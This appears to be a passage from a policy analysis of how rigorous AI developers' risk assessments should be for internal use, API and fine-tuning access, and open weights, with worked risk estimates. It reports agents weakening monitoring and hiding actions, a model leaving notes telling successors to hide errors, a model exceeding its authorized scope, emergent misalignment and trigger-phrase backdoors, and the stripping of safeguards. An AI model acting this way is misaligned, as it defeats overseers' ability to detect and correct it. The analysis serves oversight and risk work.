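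OpenAI's framework only partly covers internal use. Its assessment process applies to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. SB 53 mentions circumvention as just one example of a risk from internal use, so the framework seems narrower than the law's wording. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack would create a catastrophic risk even if the model circumvented no oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may cover some of this gap.

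Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mainly requires an argument about risk. Version 3.0, a February 2026 rewrite, centers on Risk Reports, which explain what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause harm and how the safeguards fit together. The reports end with a judgement of the overall risk, and they can cover models in internal use as well as released ones. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible in an earlier report on possible sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. Such a report can contain careful reasoning, but a reader can't tell whether "very low" means 0.01 severe events a year or 0.0001.

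Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. For capabilities that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking skills would apparently not need the same review before employees used it.

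Under any of these rules, a company can use a model internally without stating a probability of severe harm that outsiders could check.

### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's work concerns a training run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

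Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to internal use. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, quoted in the newsletter thezvi: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two claims relate to two terms in the agent example, the chance of an unauthorised action and the chance that safeguards fail.

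Apollo will have access to relevant code, data and training results, and can query intermediate versions of models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others.

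Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

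Apollo's terms are better than those of an earlier pilot. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

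Critics argue that the November agreements still fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to thezvi, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the program as a retreat from the promise.

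Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. The magazine's parent organization is suing the company, which recently fired the three researchers. But the published terms support the critics' main point. An employee, by contrast, can normally read internal messages and talk to colleagues without prior approval.

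OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since an assessor could carry trade secrets or details of a vulnerability to another company. But the company under review should not make the final decision on whether a restriction is justified. An independent arbiter with access to the disputed material could decide without publishing it.

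Assessors also need enough time. After the July breach, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the amount of material led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Longer visits should help, but testing only selected claims cannot show that a risk model includes all the important scenarios.

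### Does internal use need less rigor than a public release?

The argument for less rigor is that a company controls internal use and can withdraw the model without breaking a promise to customers. A public release, by contrast, may expose the model to millions of strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. The decision to pause the long-running model shows that a company can find problems in limited use and act on them before a release. Requiring a full risk model for every internal trial could also delay the observations that would improve the risk model.

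This argument depends on the company noticing harm in time. In the earlier calculation, the ability to withdraw a model made analysis worthless only if the company did so in at least 89 percent of cases. OpenAI has not shown that it can. According to the California complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If so, other companies have no better claim to lighter analysis than OpenAI does.

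Monitoring may also fail precisely when the company needs it. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported that two agents had weakened parts of the system during routine coding work. Suppose an agent disables the monitoring in one unauthorised action out of ten, so that nothing stops that action, and the safeguards otherwise fail with the usual probability of 0.1:

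- chance that safeguards fail: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19
- severe events a year: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.019

The estimate nearly doubles, even though nine cases out of ten are unchanged.

After a public release, customers, journalists and independent researchers find many problems that the developer missed, but they cannot test a model that only employees can use. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but nobody outside the developer would notice an agent that quietly left a weakness in the developer's code.

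An agent that helps build the next model can cause harm even after the company withdraws it, because the next model may carry a flaw the agent introduced. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an agent introduces an undetected flaw into the next model, and that the flawed model would cause 0.5 severe events after release. This adds 0.005 expected severe events for each year of internal use, half as much as the direct risk of 0.01.

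A risk model for internal use can be narrower than one for a public release, because it can cover misuse by strangers only briefly. Its analysis of unauthorised actions by the AI should be at least as rigorous, since an internal agent may have more access than any customer's agent, and fewer people may be in a position to notice what it does.

### Which tier internal use needs

None of the policies above assigns a rigor tier to internal use. Under the grading procedure, a company that accepts 0.01 severe events a year from internal use can stop at Tier 1 if its pessimistic bound is 0.001 or lower.

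Take 50,000 runs a year in which agents read a copy of the company's code, without credentials or network access. The analyst assumes a 0.0001 chance of an unauthorised action and gives the safeguards no credit. Because the agents cannot change anything that people depend on, the analyst puts the chance of severe harm at 0.0001:

- 50,000 × 0.0001 × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 severe events a year

Tier 1 is enough here if the isolation holds. If similar models have escaped from similar environments, the last figure is no longer pessimistic. Raising it to 0.01, the figure for production code, gives a bound of 0.05, which would require more than Tier 1.

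For a million runs with access to production code, the same pessimistic method gives:

- 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 severe event a year

This is a hundred times the acceptable risk, so the company needs a Tier 2 risk model unless other evidence justifies the decision. The best estimate of 0.01 equals the acceptable risk, so almost any range that reflects the uncertainty would include values above and below it. The company would then need a Tier 3 risk model, or a limited first stage if it could show that it would detect and reverse most of the severe harm.

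OpenAI's return to limited use of the long-running model resembles such a stage. However, a small replay test without published detection rates does not show that the company would catch most severe harm, and it gives little evidence of whether the company could reverse that harm.

Reducing an agent's access may take less work than building a Tier 3 model. Suppose the company removes the agent's credentials for its most critical systems, which lowers the chance that an unstopped action is severe from 0.01 to 0.001. The best estimate falls to 0.001 severe events a year. If the plausible range is 0.0002 to 0.006, the whole range is below the limit, and a Tier 2 model is enough to make the decision.

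Agents that work on monitoring, security or training the next model should generally have a Tier 3 risk model before they are widely used. They can affect the systems that the company would rely on to detect a mistake, and their errors may persist after the agents are no longer in use. Outsiders would need to reproduce the decisive results, such as the rate of unauthorised actions per hour and the share of those actions that monitors catch when an agent tries to evade them. Apollo could do part of this if OpenAI gives it representative records of internal use.

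The company should finish the required analysis before employees first give the model real credentials. Besides the usual triggers, it should grade the decision again when it allows longer tasks or lets agents edit the monitoring code. A company that doesn't want to publish its detection rates and hours of agent work could include them in its confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. That would give at least one outside body the figures it needs to check the estimate.

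## Public access through an API, and fine-tuning access

The alternative to selling access to a model through an API is keeping the model closed, so the relevant risk is how much the model adds to attackers' existing capabilities. Customers' AI agents can also cause unintended harm. Fine-tuning access adds another problem, because customers then use versions of the model that the developer did not assess before release.

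### What the developer keeps, and what each figure needs

Besides filtering requests and withdrawing the model, the developer can check its customers' identities, which lets it exclude people it has already caught misusing the model. It can also look for patterns across many requests, such as an attacker asking for each step of a plan separately.

In the misuse example, the model adds 0.005 severe events a year. Suppose the safeguards prevent 90 percent of the added successes, and the company withdraws the model after three months:

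- with safeguards: 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 severe events a year
- with withdrawal after three months: 0.0005 × 0.25 = 0.000125 severe events in total

Together, the two controls cut the first year's added risk to a fortieth of what it would otherwise be. Each figure in the calculation needs its own evidence:

| Figure | Evidence it would need | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts a year | Incident records, police and security-company reports, monitoring after release | Easy access may attract new attackers |
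| Rise in success from 0.001 to 0.0015 | Capability tests, trials comparing people with and without the model, structured expert judgement | Attackers may get more out of the model than testers did |
| 90 percent prevented | Tests by skilled attackers who can use many attempts and accounts | Blocking 90 percent of requests may prevent far fewer than 90 percent of successes |
| Withdrawal after three months | Detection rates, drills, and a named person with authority to withdraw the model | The company may not notice the misuse |

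The success figures can go out of date even if the model stays the same. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later improve the model's performance.

If the filters block 90 percent of dangerous requests but an attacker can try ten versions of a request, the chance of getting through at least once is about 0.65 if the attempts are independent, as with the persistent agent. The filters then prevent only 35 percent of the added successes. The added risk is about 0.0033 a year, instead of the 0.0005 that results from assuming they prevent 90 percent. Closing the account after the first blocked request would help, unless the attacker can easily open another.

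Withdrawal after three months depends on something prompting it. At 10 attempts a year, the company should expect 2.5 attempts in that time. If it notices one attempt in ten, there is a 78 percent chance that it notices none. Suppose it withdraws the model only if it has noticed an attempt, and otherwise keeps selling access for the rest of the year:

- (0.22 × 0.000125) + (0.78 × 0.0005) = about 0.00042 severe events

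Most of the benefit of being able to withdraw access is lost. A trial with a fixed end date would preserve it, because access would end without the company having to detect anything. Even then, attackers keep the answers they have received, so the calculation has to include attacks prepared during the trial and carried out later.

Three months can also be too long. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organizations in one month. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Anthropic's investigators reported both cases, so a developer can discover serious misuse, but the cases it discovers don't show how many it has missed.

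Jackson and colleagues propose modeling this kind of risk with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that analysts can update all of them as evidence arrives. This suits an API because monitoring provides new evidence every day, but that evidence may be weak. For example, an analyst might think attackers are equally likely to make 10 or 40 attempts a year, an average of 25. If the company detects one attempt in ten on average and sees none in three months, the analyst's estimate should fall only to about 20 a year.

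These figures don't include customers' agents. If customers run agents 100,000,000 times a year, the rate in the agent example implies 0.1 severe events a year, 200 times the 0.0005 from misuse with safeguards. Filters that look for dangerous requests would do little to prevent these events, because the customer's request may be harmless. The customer also decides what the agent can access, so the developer may not know how severe an unauthorised action could be. The developer can limit the tools it supplies and the length of a task, but not what customers connect to the API themselves.

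### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a rule for how deep an assessment should be than the company policies described earlier do. Independent experts led the drafting of the voluntary Code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

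A company that signs the Code runs lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. It chooses and justifies these points itself, and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. For example, it might run automated tests each time its number of API customers grows tenfold. If the results are worrying, it has to broaden or deepen the assessment, or start a full one.

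Before putting a model on the market, the company must complete a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and develops scenarios for them. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyzes each risk by testing the model, modeling how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
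3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If any is not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It must complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change, such as further training or new tools, that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This matters for an API because a company can change the model for all its customers overnight.

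Two provisions resemble the grading rules in nuclear and medical regulation. Companies often have to use the most advanced methods available, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, much as a bounding analysis can replace a detailed PRA. The more a decision depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly companies must test them. In the misuse example, if a company accepts a risk of 0.0005 but not 0.005, its decision depends almost entirely on the 90 percent figure, so that figure needs the most thorough tests.

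The company sets its own acceptance criteria, normally as risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be defined at least partly by capability, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also include a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, later improvements in the model, and attackers who get around the safeguards. A company that accepts 0.001 severe events a year and uses a threefold safety margin would go ahead only if its estimate were below about 0.00033, so the API estimate of 0.0005 would be too high. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

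The Code also does not require a numerical estimate. A company can describe a risk as "moderate", or its probability as "unlikely", which gives outsiders little to check. Independent evaluators must normally test the model, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. But it does not require them to review the company's estimate of how often use of the model would lead to harm. A full assessment under the Code could therefore meet most of the Tier 2 requirements but lack separate figures for attempts and safeguards, or an independent review of how the company combined them.

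The company sends its assessment to the Commission's AI Office, which could do part of that review. In their statement, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and criticized the Commission for having too little capacity to follow frontier AI developments.

### Relief for models similar to safe ones

The Code reduces the work for a model that is similar to one already judged safe. The company first needs a reference model that has completed the full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. It must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for relief on a particular risk if:

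- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- no known difference in its design, behavior, tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a particular risk does not need independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. These exemptions resemble the NRC's proposal for plants that copy a reference plant, but the Code allows differences that do not materially increase risk.

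That flexibility could let risk build up, because the Code permits a company to disregard small gains in capability. If each new model served as the reference for the next, and each added 5 percent to the risk, the tenth successor would be about 63 percent riskier than the original. Comparing every new model with the original would prevent this. Using older models as references is also questionable, since a model can qualify by its release date without ever having been fully assessed. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and customers could be using the new model throughout.

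### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require a probability, an acceptable level of risk or any particular method. Its statement of intent calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable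 risks", but no provision specifies how much analysis that involves.

The Act defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". API access, fine-tuning access and published weights therefore all count as deployment, although they leave the developer with very different controls. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count.

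New York's requirements might eventually become more specific. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, while the agency in charge of California's law lacks such broad power. The department might use this power to require summaries to include, for example, the estimated probability of severe harm. DWT also warns that the federal government may challenge both laws.

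Developers must report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. This could help a company and its regulator respond before further harm occurs. It would do less to improve the estimate of 10 attempts a year, because most reportable incidents involve actual harm, so an attack that a filter stopped would usually not qualify. The EU Code is more useful for that estimate because it treats a near miss as a possible reason to reassess a model.

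### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer often makes several release decisions about one model. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began giving access to selected organizations, with ChatGPT subscribers and API customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI also plans to offer less restrictive safeguards to more users through a program called Daybreak.

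OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to release the restricted version to the public, whether to give a small group full access, and when to enlarge that group. The risk estimate for the public version depends mainly on how well the refusals and filters work. For the small group, the estimate depends on whether the company has chosen trustworthy people and whether anyone could steal their accounts.

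Access for fewer people can be riskier. Suppose 2 percent of the ten attempts a year involve someone who has obtained full access, and the unrestricted model raises the probability of success by 0.01:

- 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002 severe events a year

This is four times the 0.0005 for the public API, although almost no attackers gain access. The company could reduce it by requiring physical security keys or by reviewing all unusual use, which is practical for a hundred customers but not for a hundred million.

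The EU Code and the RAISE Act treat this kind of split differently. Under the Code, a model's risk includes the risk from versions with few or no safeguards, and the company must report how its versions differ. Under the Act, giving a small group access might not count as deployment if the group's main purpose is to evaluate the model, but it probably would if the group's members use the model to defend real companies' systems.

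OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This resembles the danger in the agent example, and refusing dangerous requests would not remove it. A new version therefore needs its own assessment even when the previous one is already on sale. If GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to exceed its authority, it would also be a poor candidate for the Code's relief, even if the two models had similar benchmark scores. The decision to let employees use the model is separate from the decision to shelve its public release.

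### Why fine-tuning needs a separate assessment

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the developer trains a separate version of the model on them. The customer then sends requests to that version through the API. A hospital might use fine-tuning to get notes in its own format.

Researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. The 90 percent figure may therefore not apply to fine-tuned versions. Filters that run separately from the model should still work, but any protection that depends on the model refusing a request needs new tests.

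The baseline for this decision is the API without fine-tuning. Suppose half of the attackers use customised versions, for which the safeguards prevent only 50 percent of the added successes. The added 0.005 severe events a year then divide equally between the two groups:

- original model: 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.00025 a year
- customised versions: 0.0025 × 0.5 = 0.00125 a year

The total is 0.0015, so fine-tuning access adds 0.001 a year to the 0.0005 from the ordinary API.

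### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the customer's examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

The researchers then asked the new version open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it recommended dangerous actions or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the new version's rate was about 6 percent, which is a better guide to how widespread the effect was.

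A version trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. A version trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class, did not become misaligned either. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to have mattered, which would make the problem harder to find by scanning the code alone.

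The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. This version gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the phrase was present, but almost never when it was absent. A developer that tested it without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

Later studies found the effect more widely. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 percent when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026.

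In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of activity inside a model that were linked to emergent misalignment, and reversed the misalignment by training on a few hundred harmless examples. A developer that keeps the weights could look for such patterns in customers' fine-tuned versions and retrain or delete any version that has them.

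These experiments show that testing the original model, or testing the customised model only on the customer's own task, can miss an important change in behaviour. They don't show how often customised models will cause severe harm. A disturbing answer is much less serious than an unauthorised action with real tools, and most customers don't upload thousands of examples of bad advice.

A small share of such versions could affect the total substantially. Suppose 1 percent of customised versions take unauthorised actions 100 times as often as the original model, and the rest behave as before. If all versions get equal use, the average rate becomes:

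- (0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.001) = about 0.00002 per run

This is twice the original rate, so if all 1,000,000 runs in the agent example used customised versions, the risk would rise from 0.001 to about 0.002 severe events a year.

### What a clean sample can show

A developer with many customers might test a sample of their versions. Suppose it chooses 300 at random, tests each for dangerous behavior and finds no failures. If 1 percent of all versions would fail, the chance of this result would be:

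- 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 0.05

The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If it has 100,000 customised versions, almost 1,000 of them could still fail. The true rate could also be only slightly below the 1 percent that doubled the agent risk. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the company would need about 3,000 clean results.

The test must also be able to detect the problem. If it catches half of the dangerous versions, 300 clean results show only that fewer than about 2 percent are dangerous. The test may catch almost none of the versions that misbehave only after a secret phrase.

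Malicious customers are an even bigger problem, because a random sample gives little evidence about a few people who are trying to avoid detection. If 5 of the 100,000 versions belong to attackers, a random sample of 300 has only about a 1.5 percent chance of including any of them. An attacker can also make a new version after the test, or design one to pass it.

A random sample is still useful for estimating accidental failures among ordinary customers. For malicious customers, the company should test every fine-tuned version automatically and examine suspicious accounts and training data more closely. It could also hire skilled testers to pose as customers and measure how often they succeed. Finally, the company could fine-tune the model on its own to see how dangerous it could become, which would give an estimate that does not depend on catching an attacker.

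### When a modified model becomes someone else's under EU rules

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. A customer that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

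The law firm Freshfields explains that this figure is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A customer that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for other models. A customer that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

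The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result remains the same model for legal purposes, however much computing power the developer uses. A developer therefore cannot end its responsibility for a model by retraining it.

Customers of a fine-tuning service will rarely come near the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Suppose a customer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 3 million tokens:

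- 6 × 100,000,000,000 × 3,000,000 = 1.8×10¹⁸ operations

The insecure-code experiment fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples. If each had about 500 tokens, one-third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would be almost two million times the computation used for that fine-tuning. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a small set of examples can change a model's behavior.

A high threshold is a reasonable way to assign legal duties. Few hospitals or small software companies could fully assess a frontier model, and the developer has more information and control. But the developer then has to include customised versions in its own risk model, because nobody else will be required to assess most of them. The Code supports this by requiring safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model.

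### Which tier each kind of access needs

Neither the Code nor the RAISE Act assigns a rigor tier to API or fine-tuning access, so the tiers below come from applying the grading procedure. Suppose a company accepts 0.01 severe events a year from all outside access to a model. It should divide that limit among the kinds of access, because giving each one its own limit of 0.01 would let the total grow with every new service.

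The earlier Tier 1 bound for misuse was 0.1 severe events a year, which is too high for any of these shares. Assume also that the other evidence would not justify the decision without a risk model. The company then needs at least Tier 2 for each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Share of the limit | Best estimate | Plausible range | Required tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API, 1,000,000 agent runs a year | 0.006 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 to 0.005 | 2 |
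| Full capabilities for a small group | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0004 to 0.01 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning for vetted customers | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 to 0.001 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning for anyone | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0004 to 0.01 | 3 |

The two fine-tuning rows are alternatives that would use the same share. All the ranges are invented, and a real company would have to justify them.

The public API estimate combines 0.0005 from misuse with 0.001 from agents. Tier 2 is enough because the whole range is below the company's limit for this kind of access. The company should not treat this as approval for 100,000,000 runs, which would raise the agent risk to 0.1, far above the limit. More analysis would not lower that risk. The company would need better safeguards or agents with fewer permissions, and then a new estimate.

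For full access, the best estimate equals the limit, so the range extends both above and below that limit. The procedure requires Tier 3 unless the company can detect and reverse most of the severe harm, which is unlikely if an attacker uses the model to break into critical systems. Outsiders should reproduce the results on what the unrestricted model adds to an attack and how easily someone can get into a trusted account. If better account security cut the share of attempts with full access from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the best estimate would fall to 0.0002, and Tier 2 might be enough.

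If anyone can fine-tune the AI model, the estimate is 0.002, half from misuse and half from agents. The developer can delete a dangerous version, but finding none in a random sample does not show that it would find one in time. Tier 3 would require outsiders to reproduce the failure rate for versions that skilled testers had deliberately made dangerous. Vetting customers and testing every version could be easier. If these measures reduced both parts of the estimate to a tenth, the total would be 0.0002, and a Tier 2 risk model would be enough to settle the decision.

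A less capable model may need only Tier 1 if an independent reviewer agrees that skilled testers got no useful help from it, even from versions they had fine-tuned for attacks. The company would still need a low upper bound on what customers' agents could do.

Besides the usual triggers, the company should repeat the grading when it admits a new group of customers or accepts new types of training data. It should also repeat it before loosening its filters, which customers may demand because the filters sometimes block harmless requests. In the misuse example, if the safeguards prevented 80 percent of the added successes instead of 90 percent, the added risk would double from 0.0005 to 0.001 severe events a year.

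## Publishing a model's weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can keep private data on their own computers and don't depend on the developer to maintain a service. The figures below compare publication with keeping the model closed, the same baseline as for API access.

### What the developer gives up

When a company finds a fault in a model behind an API, it can withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and report more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face.

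The developer also can't see how people use the model, so it learns of misuse only from victims, police or researchers, and it has no accounts to close when it does. If the estimate of 10 attempts a year in the misuse example is wrong, the developer may never find out.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what people do to the model. They can leave out any filters that come with it and train it to stop refusing requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An altered model may pass through several more hands, often in different countries, before it causes harm. A risk model for publication therefore has to cover the most dangerous versions that people are likely to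 make, as well as the version the developer tested.

### Five years instead of three months

In the misuse example, suppose attackers benefit from the published model for five years:

- published weights: 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 severe events
- API with safeguards, withdrawn after three months: 0.000125 severe events

Publishing the weights adds 200 times as much risk as offering the model through an API. The longer exposure accounts for a factor of 20 and the loss of the safeguards for a factor of 10, and both factors assume the API is well run. If the company sold access for the same five years, the API would add 0.0025 severe events and the ratio would fall to 10. If attackers could also retry their requests until the filters prevented only 35 percent of the added successes, the API would add about 0.016 severe events, and publication would be only about one and a half times as risky. The comparison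 also assumes 10 attempts a year in both cases, although attackers may prefer a model they can use without being monitored.

The added risk is unlikely to stay at 0.005 a year. People will build better tools around the model, which could make it more useful to attackers. It could also become less useful as defences improve and attackers gain access to other models that are just as capable. The five-year total varies widely between these cases:

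- added risk grows by 50 percent a year: about 0.066 severe events
- added risk halves each year: about 0.01 severe events

The company has to allow for both assumptions before it publishes the weights, whereas with an API it could start with either one and correct it after a year. It also has to justify the five-year period, since copies of the model will still exist afterward.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

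Before gpt-oss, Google, Meta and other developers of open-weight models mostly estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates don't apply once someone has trained the model to comply. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried, as an attacker might, to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it.

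The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, they first removed the model's refusals almost completely without making it less capable. They then trained one version to excel at biology and another at cyberattacks. They did not try this for AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they considered the model far from dangerous in that area.

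The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold, to test whether an attacker could reach a dangerous level of capability. They also compared the versions with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to test how much the release would add to what attackers already had.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but at least one other came close on most tests. On the cyberattack tests, it scored below o3, and no model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Extra training in cybersecurity barely helped, because most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add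 slightly to biological capabilities but would not significantly advance them. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that better software around the model might improve its results, which matters for a model people will keep for years. They also compared models only by their test scores, although attackers may prefer one that is cheaper to run or easier to alter.

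Risk modelers can use the study to estimate only an attacker's chance of success, not the number of attackers or how long the model would remain useful to them. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. A model that roughly matches o3 in biology is therefore not far below dangerous capability.

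### What the outside reviewers could check

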